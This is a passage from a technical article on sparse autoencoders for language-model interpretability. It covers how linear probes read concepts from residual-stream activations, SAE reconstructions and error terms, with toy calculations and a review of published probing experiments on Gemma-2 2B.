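# Where concept information resides in sparse autoencoder reconstructions, residual streams and error terms

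## Residual stream activations, autoencoder reconstructions, error terms and linear probes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. It reconstructs each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope each direction will stand for something a person can name, such as Arabic script, legal language or an apostrophe. The reconstruction rarely matches the original activation exactly, and the difference between them is called the error term. If the activations carry information about a concept, such as whether a statement is true, that information may be in the reconstruction, the error term, or both. Researchers look for it by training simple classifiers on each part and comparing their accuracy.

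### The residual stream and the directions in it

A transformer, the design behind current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the path between the layers as a "residual stream". Each layer takes its input from the stream by a linear projection, computes something, and adds the result back in. After layer n, the vector for a token is therefore a plain sum:

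x = embedding + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer n

This vector x is the residual stream activation, or "the activation" for short. What one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer subtracts it, so an activation from the middle of a model mixes the results of many earlier computations. These results also have to share a limited number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues count about 100 times as many neurons in the first 25 layers of a 50-layer transformer as there are dimensions in the stream.

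The individual coordinates of x have no special status, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the weight matrices to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions. They usually assume the linear representation hypothesis, which says that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the current form of the hypothesis to a 2022 paper. The strong version, that this holds for every feature a network uses, has counterexamples. Some language models represent the days of the week on a circle, and the numbers in two-digit addition on a spiral. The weak version, that it holds for some features, is hard to falsify, and evidence for one concept in one model does not carry over to other concepts or models.

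A linear probe's accuracy also depends on how the concept is defined. Lee and colleagues cite the example of a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes on its activations were only 62–75% accurate at distinguishing white pieces from black. Accuracy rose to 99% when the labels were changed to "my piece" and "your piece".

A space with d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model probably needs to represent more concepts than that. Under the superposition hypothesis, the model represents concepts as overlapping directions, which works as long as few concepts are present at once. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) gives superposition as the reason single neurons often respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the small model studied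 in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the claim that a model represents features linearly from the claim that a linear readout can recover them. The hypothesis tends to combine the two, but the first can be true without the second. When directions overlap, measuring the activation along one of them also picks up some of the activation along its neighbours.

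### From the activation to a reconstruction and an error term

An SAE tries to undo the superposition. Its first half, the encoder, multiplies the activation by a weight matrix W, adds a bias b, and applies a sparsity rule σ that sets most of the results to zero. The second half, the decoder, multiplies what is left by a matrix D and adds another bias c. In the form that Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give (with different letters), and with the error term that Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, define, the whole procedure takes three lines:

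latents: f = σ(Wx + b)

reconstruction: x̂ = Df + c

error term: ε = x − x̂

Each entry of f is the activation strength of one latent, a unit of the dictionary, and the matching column of D is that latent's decoder direction. The dictionary has many more latents than the activation has dimensions. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations.

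Three sparsity rules are common, and they act on the numbers Wx + b, the pre-activations:

- ReLU sets negative values to zero and keeps the rest.
- TopK keeps the k largest values and sets all others to zero.
- JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged.

Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss of the form ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f). The first term is the squared length of the error term. The second penalises activity in the code f, and λ sets how much this penalty counts relative to the first term. ReLU versions usually penalise the sum of the latents' strengths (the L1 penalty), while the JumpReLU version of Rajamanoharan and colleagues penalises the number of active latents. TopK needs no penalty because it fixes the number of active latents directly.

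The L1 penalty increases with how strongly a latent activates, so it pushes the SAE to underestimate how strongly a feature is present. If the right strength along some direction is 2 and the latent gives 1.8, the missing 0.2 stays in the error term, even though the SAE learned that direction. An error term can therefore contain traces of concepts for which the dictionary has a good latent.

In a toy case with three dimensions and four latents, let the activation be x = (2, 1, 1), let both biases be zero, and let the decoder directions be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0.6, 0.8) and (0, 0, −1). The encoder uses the same four directions, as in the SAEs of Cunningham and colleagues, so each latent's pre-activation is the dot product of x with its direction. For the third latent this is 0 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, and the four pre-activations are (2, 1, 1.4, −1). The table gives the outcome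 under each rule.

| Sparsity rule | Latents f | Reconstruction x̂ | Error term ε | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (2, 1, 1.4, 0) | (2, 1.84, 1.12) | (0, −0.84, −0.12) | 0.72 |
| TopK, k = 2 | (2, 0, 1.4, 0) | (2, 0.84, 1.12) | (0, 0.16, −0.12) | 0.04 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1.5 | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | 2.00 |

ReLU overshoots in the second coordinate because the second and third directions overlap, so the reconstruction includes the same part of x twice. Training would normally fit the weights to the rule and shrink these gaps, so the table does not rank the three rules. It does show that the error term depends on the SAE as much as on the model. With the same activation and dictionary, ε is small in one row and contains two whole coordinates of x in another.

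Two numbers summarise an SAE. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token; on the single token above it would be 3, 2 and 1. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction reproduces:

explained variance = 1 − (sum of ‖x − x̂‖² over all tokens) / (sum of ‖x − x̄‖² over all tokens)

where x̄ is the mean activation. An SAE that always returned the mean would score 0 and a perfect one 1. If the mean in the toy case were zero, the TopK error of 0.04 would be 0.7% of the activation's squared length of 6, and the reconstruction would account for the other 99.3%.

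For a given training method and dictionary size, fewer active latents normally mean a worse reconstruction. Good scores on both sparsity and reconstruction do not guarantee that the dictionary has learned anything of interest. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly and have no structure. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that squared error assigns an SAE's capacity by distance in activation space, which does not directly measure whether a given target remains predictable from the reconstruction. An SAE can therefore drop a concept that moves the activation only slightly with almost no increase in squared error.

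### Linear probes and AUC

To find out whether a vector carries a concept, researchers collect texts, label each one for the concept, run them through the model and save the vectors. They then train a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies the entries of the vector by learned weights and adds them up. The usual kind is logistic regression, which turns the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · v + b)))

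Here v is the vector, w the weights and b a bias (separate from the encoder's). Training picks w and b so that p is high on examples with the concept and low on those without, usually with a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting. The vector v can be x, x̂ or ε, since all three have the same number of dimensions. A high score shows that the label is linearly predictable from that vector, but not that the model uses the information.

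The concepts can be almost anything that a dataset labels. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, including whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence entails another, and whether a text contains the phrase "living room". They took the activation at the last token of each text so that it could reflect the whole text.

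They scored their probes by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a probe gives three positive examples scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two negative ones 0.5 and 0.2. The positive example scores higher in five of the six pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Unlike accuracy, AUC does not depend on the cut-off between "yes" and "no".

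### Why researchers turned to labelled concepts

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model actually uses, so researchers can't check an SAE's dictionary against one. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of whether an SAE is working, comparable to test loss in ordinary machine learning, but wrote that they "have yet to find anything satisfactory". Instead, they read through features by hand, counted how often features fired, measured reconstruction loss, and used toy models whose true features they knew.

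Synthetic data allows a direct check of feature recovery, and the results suggest that indirect checks can mislead. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, reports an experiment with 128 known generating features. A TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them with 20 active latents but only 23.4% with 50, although allowing more active latents ordinarily makes reconstruction easier. It is unclear how far these figures apply to real activations. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat them as evidence that recovery is sensitive to design choices, and they advise measuring reconstruction and recovery separately.

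Labelled concepts provide a test independent of the SAE's training. The labels come from people or existing datasets and are not used in training, so an SAE cannot score well just by being tuned to its own loss. The test is still biased because it relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge for their version. A model may have no use for the category "front-page headline", so an SAE without a latent for it has not necessarily failed. This objection applies most strongly to tests of single latents. A probe on the whole reconstruction can combine all the directions in it, and tests only whether the reconstruction preserves the information.

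### How the question developed, 2023 to 2025

In September 2023, Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual streams of two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and found the SAE features easier to interpret than neurons or principal components. In October, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer, using dictionaries of up to 131,072 features. In separate work on sparse probing that year, Gurnee and co-authors studied how few neurons a probe needs to predict a label. Gao and colleagues applied this idea to SAEs in June 2024. For each of 61 labelled datasets, they fitted a separate logistic probe to each latent and recorded the best one.

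Concern about the error term began in March 2024 with Gurnee's *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*. Gurnee replaced activations in a language model with their reconstructions and, for comparison, with random points at the same distance from the original activations. The reconstructions changed the model's next-token predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. If the error term were random noise, the reconstructions should have done no more harm than the random points. But the result depends on how the random points are chosen. Engels and colleagues cite follow-up work in which the gap disappeared when the points were shifted from the original activations along differences between real activations.

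Gao and colleagues then found that error falls as dictionaries grow, but that the trend fits much better with a constant term for error that remains at any dictionary size. Engels and colleagues called the unexplained remainder "dark matter" and showed that part of it can be linearly predicted from the activation. In February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues published 113 tasks that have become a common benchmark. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses them to test whether one or five latents are enough to identify a class.

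### Three places a concept could be

The activation x is the sum of the reconstruction x̂ and the error term ε, so any linear score on x is the sum of a score on x̂ and a score on ε. The TopK row of the toy case has an example of each possible outcome.

1. **The concept sits in the reconstruction.** Along the direction (1, 0, 0) the activation scores 2, the reconstruction 2 and the error term 0. If real concepts behave like this, the SAE has kept what a classifier needs, and it makes sense to go on and search the latents for it.
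2. **The concept sits in the error term.** Along (0, 0.8, −0.6) the activation scores 0.2, the reconstruction 0 and the error term 0.2. The concept has vanished from a reconstruction that accounts for 99.3% of the activation's squared length, and anyone who monitored the model through its latents alone would miss it.
3. **The concept sits in both.** Along (0, 1, 0) the activation scores 1, of which 0.84 comes from the reconstruction and 0.16 from the error term.

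One token can only illustrate the arithmetic, since a probe needs many examples with the concept and many without. In real models, the third outcome may occur because the SAE learned the concept's direction but underestimates its strength, as the L1 penalty encourages, or because the model represents the concept along several directions and the dictionary covers only some of them.

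## What a probe on each part can and cannot show

Along a fixed direction, the score of the residual stream x is the sum of the scores of the reconstruction x̂ and the error term ε, but the AUCs of three separately trained probes do not add up this way. If a study finds AUCs of 0.95 on x, 0.93 on x̂ and 0.90 on ε, those results are consistent with several quite different accounts of where the concept information is.

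### Information and readability

The reconstruction and the error term are both functions of x. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no function of a variable holds more information about a label than the variable itself. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, brought the theorem into the debate about probing. Let y be the label and I(y; x) the mutual information, which is the number of bits by which knowing x reduces uncertainty about y. Then:

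I(y; x) ≥ I(y; x̂) and I(y; x) ≥ I(y; ε)

Together the two parts hold exactly what x holds, since adding them gives x back. The total therefore splits as follows:

I(y; x) = I(y; x̂) + I(y; ε | x̂)

The last term is the information about the label that ε adds to x̂, which equals the information the reconstruction lost. It can be zero even when ε alone predicts the label perfectly.

Mutual information ignores how hard the information is to extract. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Conditional probing* with an encrypted document, which has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text but is useless to a reader without the key. They prefer to measure usable information, meaning what a restricted family of probes can extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) introduced this idea and points out that computation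 can "create usable information", so usable information need not obey the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) adds that such a computation makes existing information easier to use without creating any new information.

Linear probes are a restricted family of this kind. If an autoencoder were purely linear and returned x̂ = Mx for some fixed matrix M, a probe with weights w on x̂ would give the same scores as a probe with weights Mᵀw on x. Neither x̂ nor ε could then be more linearly readable than x. The sparsity rule makes an SAE nonlinear, so a linear probe on x̂ or ε can beat one on x, even with unlimited training data.

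### Redundancy

Suppose one coordinate of the activation is +1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, and the SAE scales that coordinate by 0.8. The coordinate is then ±0.8 in the reconstruction and ±0.2 in the error term. Without noise, a threshold at zero classifies every example correctly in the activation, the reconstruction and the error term, so all three AUCs are 1. The error term has no information about the concept that is not also in the reconstruction. The L1 penalty tends to shrink latents, which produces this pattern, so a perfect AUC on the error term does not show that the dictionary lacks the concept.

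Adding independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the coordinate in each part lowers the AUC on ε from 1 to 0.92, while the AUC on x̂ stays above 0.999. The drop on ε is small given that the error term has only a quarter of the reconstruction's signal. Measuring the 80/20 split itself would require dividing a fixed probe's score between the two parts.

### Small directions

Now suppose the activation has two independent coordinates. One has a variance of 99 and is unrelated to the concept. The other is +1 or −1 depending on the concept, and has a variance of 1. An SAE that returns the large coordinate exactly and sets the small one to zero has an explained variance of 0.99. The AUC is 1 on x, 0.5 on x̂ and 1 on ε. Real activations have many more dimensions, which makes such losses easier to overlook. With 1,000 dimensions, the average direction has 0.1% of the variance,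 so the missing 1% could be all the variance of ten average directions.

A network can use a direction that explains little of the variance in its activations. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small network trained to classify two features of its input, one a simple linear function and the other highly nonlinear. The network classified both without error on held-out data, but in its last hidden layer the linear feature explained over 50% of the variance and the nonlinear one only about 5%. Part of the reason is that networks learn simple features first, and training on the nonlinear feature first narrowed the gap. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) warns that autoencoders trained on squared error may therefore neglect features that matter to the model's computations.

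A probe on x can also score highly when the concept accounts for very little of x's variance. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, passed two known variables through a fixed random transformation and then through a small network with random, untrained weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear readout recovered both variables almost perfectly. They then tested the reverse direction. At a width of 1,024, the two variables linearly predicted about 20% of the variance in the random network and 99% in a network trained with a penalty on large weights, although the readout was near perfect in both.

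### Readability that the SAE creates

Let a and b each be +1 or −1, and let the activation be x = (a, b). The concept to detect is XOR, which is true when a and b differ. Suppose the SAE exactly reconstructs the two points where a and b differ, but returns (0.5, 0.5) for (1, 1) and (−1.5, −1.5) for (−1, −1).

| Activation x | XOR | Reconstruction x̂ | Error term ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | false | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
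| (−1, −1) | false | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (1, −1) | true | (1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| (−1, 1) | true | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) |

No linear probe can recover XOR from x. Ignoring the bias, which shifts all four scores equally, any choice of weights gives opposite corners opposite scores. The false cases therefore score s and −s and the true cases t and −t, so the AUC is exactly 0.5. In the reconstruction, no linear probe separates the cases perfectly, but the best linear score has an AUC of 0.75. In the error term, either coordinate alone separates them perfectly.

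An ordinary ReLU SAE with four latents, one for each corner, gives exactly these outputs if one latent's contribution is half the correct size and another's is one and a half times the correct size. The error term then shows which corners the SAE got wrong, and this happens to match the label.

Linear probes have read XORs of seemingly unrelated features from a real language model's activations. In the discussion of *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, one commenter suggests that these XORs could be a side effect of how the model represents the individual features. If its representation of feature A differs slightly but systematically depending on whether feature B is present, a probe can pick up the XOR of the two.

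The discussion also raises the problem that a concept can look readable in the error term only because the training data never varied something else. Suppose a is whether a statement is true, b is whether it is about geography, and every training example is about geography. In the toy case, b is then always +1, and the error term is (0.5, 0.5) for true statements and zero for false ones. A truth probe on ε has an AUC of 1 on this data. On statements about other subjects, b is −1, the pattern reverses, and the same probe's AUC is 0. A probe trained on x would use the first coordinate and still have an AUC of 1 on those statements.

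### Why the scores do not add up

The table compares the toy cases without noise. Its last column is for a probe whose input is x̂ and ε concatenated.

| Case | x | x̂ | ε | x̂ and ε together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Small direction | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| XOR | 0.5 | at most 0.75 | 1 | 1 |

A probe on the error term scores 1 in every row because the error term contains a leftover copy of the concept, the only copy, or a pattern that the SAE's mistakes made readable, depending on the row. "Readable in the error term" is therefore a much weaker claim than "stored only in the error term". The stronger claim requires at least that a probe on x̂ performs near chance, and even that result shows only that the concept isn't linearly readable from x̂. In the XOR case, the reconstruction has four distinct outputs, so x̂ alone determines a and b.

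The double-length probe is a version of conditional probing, introduced by Hewitt and colleagues. They train one probe on a baseline and another on the baseline joined to the representation under study, then take the difference in scores, so the representation isn't penalized for lacking information the baseline already has. They tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. When they subtracted the scores of separate probes, the first layer led the second by 0.04 bits on part-of-speech tags (0.20 against 0.16). Conditioning on the input layer halved the lead to 0.02 bits (0.22 against 0.20).

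For an SAE, the baseline is a probe on x̂ alone. Giving the probe ε as well produces a gain of zero in the redundancy case and 0.5 in the small-direction case. A probe on x is equivalent to a double-length probe that must use the same weights for x̂ and ε, so with enough data the unconstrained double-length probe can match it or do better. If it does clearly better, the SAE's nonlinearity has made something linearly readable that was not before.

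### What the probe itself contributes

Researchers had criticized probing long before anyone applied it to SAEs, and Belinkov (2021) reviews its shortcomings in *Probing Classifiers*. One concern is that a probe may learn the task itself and reveal little about the representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019) note in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that preserves all the information in its input.

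Their remedy is a control task. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred. A probe can succeed on this task only by memorizing each word's tag. They call the difference between real and control accuracy "selectivity". On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5, because it learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones.

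Selectivity can also change the result of comparing two representations, as SAE studies do. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to read from the first layer. A reconstruction and an error term could differ in the same way. A suitable control for text-level concepts would assign a random label to each final token, or to each text source, and train all three probes on those labels.

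*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The paper uses two controls for this. One gives all states at a position the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

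The simplest control shuffles all labels at random and retrains the probe. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) repeats this ten times and takes the mean. On held-out data the AUC should be close to 0.5, and its spread across shuffles shows how much a score can vary by chance. Shuffling breaks the labels' link to every confound as well as to the concept, so this control can't show whether the original probe relied on a confound.

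Control tasks also have critics. Pimentel and colleagues reject the distinction between a probe learning the task and a representation encoding it. They argue that probing should estimate mutual information, so the most accurate probe is always the best one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task, which made it look unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. The representation may help with the random control task too, so a high score may not be due to the probe alone.

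The first objection is much weaker for SAEs, because an SAE is supposed to find directions and a linear probe tests for a direction. The second objection still applies, and is a reason to compare control scores across x, x̂ and ε using the same type of probe rather than treat any single score as a measure of memorization.

Another control keeps the labels and replaces the SAE. This matters because, in the redundancy case, any split that leaves a fixed fraction of the concept in ε gives a perfect score, however meaningless the split. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, includes SAEs with random weights and one with a shuffled decoder when auditing benchmarks on synthetic data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze parts of SAEs instead of training them fully, and found that probes on five latents did only 3–8% worse than with fully trained SAEs.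 Those scores are for probes on latents, but the same substitution works for probes on x̂ and ε. If a random SAE's error term scores as well as a trained one's, the score is little evidence of what training left out.

### Readable and used

A probe can also find information that the model never uses. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether models represent which concept is the parent of another. In Qwen3 14B, a linear map often recovered the relation with reasonable accuracy, but the directions it found only weakly affected the model's word predictions. None of the controls above would detect this, because they all test the probe without changing the model.

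The alternative is to intervene on the representation. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a method by Elazar and co-authors that uses a probe to find a feature's direction, removes it from the representation, and measures how much the model's performance changes. Interventions can separate features that a probe cannot tell apart. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) found that removing features shared by a truth probe and the model flipped up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for features that only the probe relied on. The corresponding test for a concept readable in ε is to change ε and see whether the model's output changes.

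### Superposition and new combinations of concepts

A low probe score does not show that a concept is absent, because under superposition a model can represent a concept as a direction that no linear probe detects well. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes linear probes unreliable when familiar concepts appear in new combinations.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that if at most k of a model's m concepts are active at once, a nonlinear decoder can recover them from roughly k log(m/k) dimensions, while a linear decoder that works for every possible combination needs roughly (k²/log k) log(m/k). The k² comes from interference between overlapping directions. In the worst case, all k active concepts push another concept's score the same way, so each overlap has to be smaller than about 1/k. Random directions in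 d dimensions overlap by about 1/√d, so d has to grow like k². The linear limit also holds for yes-or-no classification, so adding a bias and a nonlinear output to the probe barely helps.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues put in numbers. With a million concepts and 100 active at once, the formulas give about 920 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and 20,000 for linear recovery. A typical transformer has 4,096. (These figures leave out the constants in the formulas, so they only indicate scale.)

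The worst case may be rare, however. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, shows that if concept directions are random, interference partly cancels out on a typical input, and the number of dimensions needed grows with k rather than k². If active concepts have strength 1, there is no noise, and the readout may be off by 0.5 and fail 1% of the time, Vompa's condition gives about 15,300 dimensions for the same 100 active concepts out of a million. That figure assumes all million concepts must be readable at once, but a probing study usually tests one. For a single concept, the same bound gives about 4,200 dimensions, close to what real models have. On this account, linear probes should work for many concepts much of the time.

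Real concept directions are not random, though. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which occur together and can have similar directions, so each helps a decoder detect the other. This similarity doesn't help with a phrase such as "Christmas in July".

The main experiment in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* tests such cases with synthetic data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues generated sparse vectors of concept strengths and compressed them into fewer dimensions with a random matrix. The task was to predict whether the first concept's strength was above 0.5. Whenever that concept was active, the other active concepts came from the first half of the concept list in training and from the second half at test time. The methods they compared included linear probes, SAEs and sparse coding, which runs a separate search on each input for a few dictionary directions that add up to it.

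With up to 500 concepts, linear probes reached an accuracy of 0.83 on the new combinations, and sparse coding with a learned dictionary reached 0.92. Sparse coding with the true dictionary reached about 0.97, so the information had survived compression. The gap was wider in one setting with 100 concepts, 10 of them active, and 47 dimensions, where the linear probe reached 0.68 and the learned dictionary 0.88. SAE latents gave no consistent advantage over the compressed vectors. Replacing the SAE's encoder with sparse coding on the same dictionary did not help much, because the dictionary's directions were wrong. The dictionary learned for sparse coding also failed once there were thousands of concepts.

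The design makes the test harder than superposition alone would. In training, concepts from the second half of the list appear only when the target concept is inactive, so a probe can learn to treat them as evidence that the target is inactive. At test time, they always accompany the target. The drop therefore reflects both interference and a spurious correlation, and the experiment does not measure how much each contributes. The near-perfect result with the true dictionary shows that a good enough decoder avoids both.

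It is still unclear whether linear probes fail this way on real language models. On eight text-classification datasets with activations from Gemma-2-2B, Barin-Pacela and colleagues measured a mean accuracy of 95.8% for sparse coding, 95.6% for linear probes and 94.6% for a TopK SAE. But the test texts were of the same kind as the training texts, and they know of no public benchmark that holds out particular combinations of concepts in natural language.

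## Training the three probes so that the comparison is fair

A gap between the AUCs on x, x̂ and ε can come from how researchers trained the probes. Tim Hua ran into this problem while probing Gemma-2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, for the post *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* (Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues, 2025). The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for the Gemma 2 models. Probes on the error term at first scored slightly higher than probes on the full activation. After Hua changed the fitting method, every probe improved and those on the activation scored highest.

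### Why combinations of concepts might end up in the error term

Hua suspected that an SAE leaves combinations of concepts in its error term, even if the model uses them. For example, a model that has one direction for "Alice is speaking" and another for "the statement contains a negation" may also have directions for both at once (AND) or exactly one of them (XOR). Hua calls the simple directions "canonical latents" and the combinations "derived latents". There would be far more combinations than simple concepts, since 1,000 concepts form 499,500 pairs. Most pairs would occur rarely, and Hua expected their directions to add little to the length of the activation, so an SAE could drop them with almost no increase in squared error.

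There is a theoretical reason to expect these directions to exist. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, call a yes-or-no feature linearly represented if some fixed vector r reads it off almost exactly:

|r · a − f| < δ on every input

Here a is the activation, f is 1 or 0, and δ is a small tolerance. This is stricter than requiring a probe to separate the two classes, because the scores within each class must also stay close together. They prove that a one-layer network with random, untrained weights almost certainly represents the AND of every pair of its inputs in this sense. The proof requires few inputs to be active at once and on the order of 1/δ² neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors.

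The readout for one pair counts a neuron positively if its weights from the two inputs have the same sign, and negatively if they have opposite signs. When both inputs are on, their effects add up in the first group and partly cancel in the second, so the total rises. When only one is on, the two groups balance on average.

XOR then follows from AND:

a XOR b = a + b − 2(a AND b)

If a linear readout recovers a, b and their AND to within δ, it recovers the XOR to within 4δ. *Compressed Computation* (2025) suggests more generally that if sparse features lie in sufficiently random directions, a linear readout can approximate any Boolean circuit of them, with some error. A probe could therefore find a combination that the model does not use.

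### The XOR experiment

Hua followed a design by Sam Marks. In each text, "Alice" or "Bob" states that a city is or is not in some country. The three basic properties are who is speaking, whether the statement is negated, and whether it is true. Each pair of properties gives one XOR, such as "Alice is speaking or the statement is true, but not both". Hua trained linear probes for all six labels at the last token, using the activation, the reconstruction and the error term.

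In Marks's experiment on Llama 2 13B, probe accuracy on such XORs was perfect or nearly perfect. Marks also noted that a probe can reach 75% accuracy on an XOR without detecting it. If the four combinations of two properties are equally common, a probe for "at least one of them" is right on three of the four. AUC avoids this problem because such a probe scores only 0.5, as in the toy XOR case. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, accuracy on the XOR of speaker and negation no longer beat the 75% baseline. In theory, random weights may be enough for a probe to detect an XOR, but in that model detection seems to have depended on training.

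In Gemma-2 2B, the probes recovered the XORs more accurately from the error term than from the reconstruction, as Hua had predicted. But accuracy on the reconstruction was also very high, so the SAE had not discarded the combinations. Hua's best guess was that their directions are spread over various subspaces and that the reconstruction covers enough of them.

Hua hypothesized that the model may use the XOR directions and that the SAE misses them because they are rare and weak. Marks suggested to Hua a simpler explanation, that there is no reason for the SAE to learn the XORs because they are arbitrary directions with no natural meaning. If Marks is right, an SAE that leaves them out has not missed anything of interest. Under both explanations, XORs should be easier to read from the error term than from the reconstruction, so probe accuracy cannot show which is correct.

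Neither account explains why the error-term probes also had higher test accuracy than the reconstruction and activation probes on the basic properties. Negation, for example, is not a derived property, and we would expect an SAE to learn it. The advantage appears for every label, which suggests that the experimental setup causes it.

### Arbitrary datasets and the reversal

Hua then trained probes for arbitrary concepts, using datasets from the 113-task collection of Kantamneni and colleagues. Probes on the error term were again consistently more accurate than probes on the activation. This was surprising but possible, because an SAE is nonlinear.

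Hua first trained all these probes with AdamW, a standard neural network optimiser that adjusts the weights in many small steps. Momentum (0.9 and 0.999) and weight decay (0.01) were left at their defaults. Hua then refitted the probes by logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared length of the weight vector to the loss. Both methods produce a linear classifier, so only the fitting changed.

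Accuracy rose for all three inputs and was highest for the activation. Hua concluded that the error term's earlier advantage was "likely due to the quirks of AdamW", and advised scepticism about all probing results obtained with it. That advice is broader than the evidence, because Hua did not compare logistic regression with a well-tuned AdamW probe. The evidence better supports the conclusion that default settings can reverse the order of x and ε. The XOR comparison also relied on AdamW probes, so it is weak evidence that the error term is a better place to look for combinations.

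### Removing unrelated latents

Before the reversal, Hua had considered another explanation for the error term's advantage. Most active latents are unrelated to the concept being probed. Subtracting the reconstruction removes their contributions, which might make the concept easier for the probe to detect.

Hua tested this by using the SAE to remove only the unrelated latents. If fᵢ is the strength of latent i and dᵢ its decoder direction, the probe's input is:

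x − Σ fᵢdᵢ (summed over the unrelated latents)

This input equals the error term plus the decoder bias and the contributions of the relevant latents. If unrelated latents had been making the probe on x worse, this input should have outperformed x, but it did not really do so. Hua thinks removing some irrelevant directions may still help, but probably too little to matter.

With enough data, a linear probe can learn to ignore an irrelevant direction. Removing that direction could help more when training examples are scarce, because it leaves fewer accidental patterns for the probe to fit.

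### The steering check

Hua also tested whether the truth probes found directions that affect the model's output. Each prompt contained two statements about cities with their correct verdicts, then a new statement followed by "This statement is:". Hua trained new truth probes with AdamW at the final colon and used their directions to push the next-token prediction towards or away from "True". As Hua expected, the direction from the error-term probe steered less well.

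This fits the idea that the reconstruction keeps most of what the model uses to judge truth. But AdamW's settings also affect a probe's direction, so poor training could have weakened the steering. The best direction for classification also may not be the best one for steering. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces how a model computes a concept using the difference between the two classes' mean activations, because that direction affects the model's output more than the direction from logistic regression does. To measure accuracy, the paper uses a different direction, which corrects for variation in activations within each class.

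A fairer steering test would compute the difference in means separately from x, x̂ and ε, scale the three directions to the same length, and compare their effects. Without the scaling, a shorter vector could steer less well simply because it makes a smaller change.

### Why the size of the input matters

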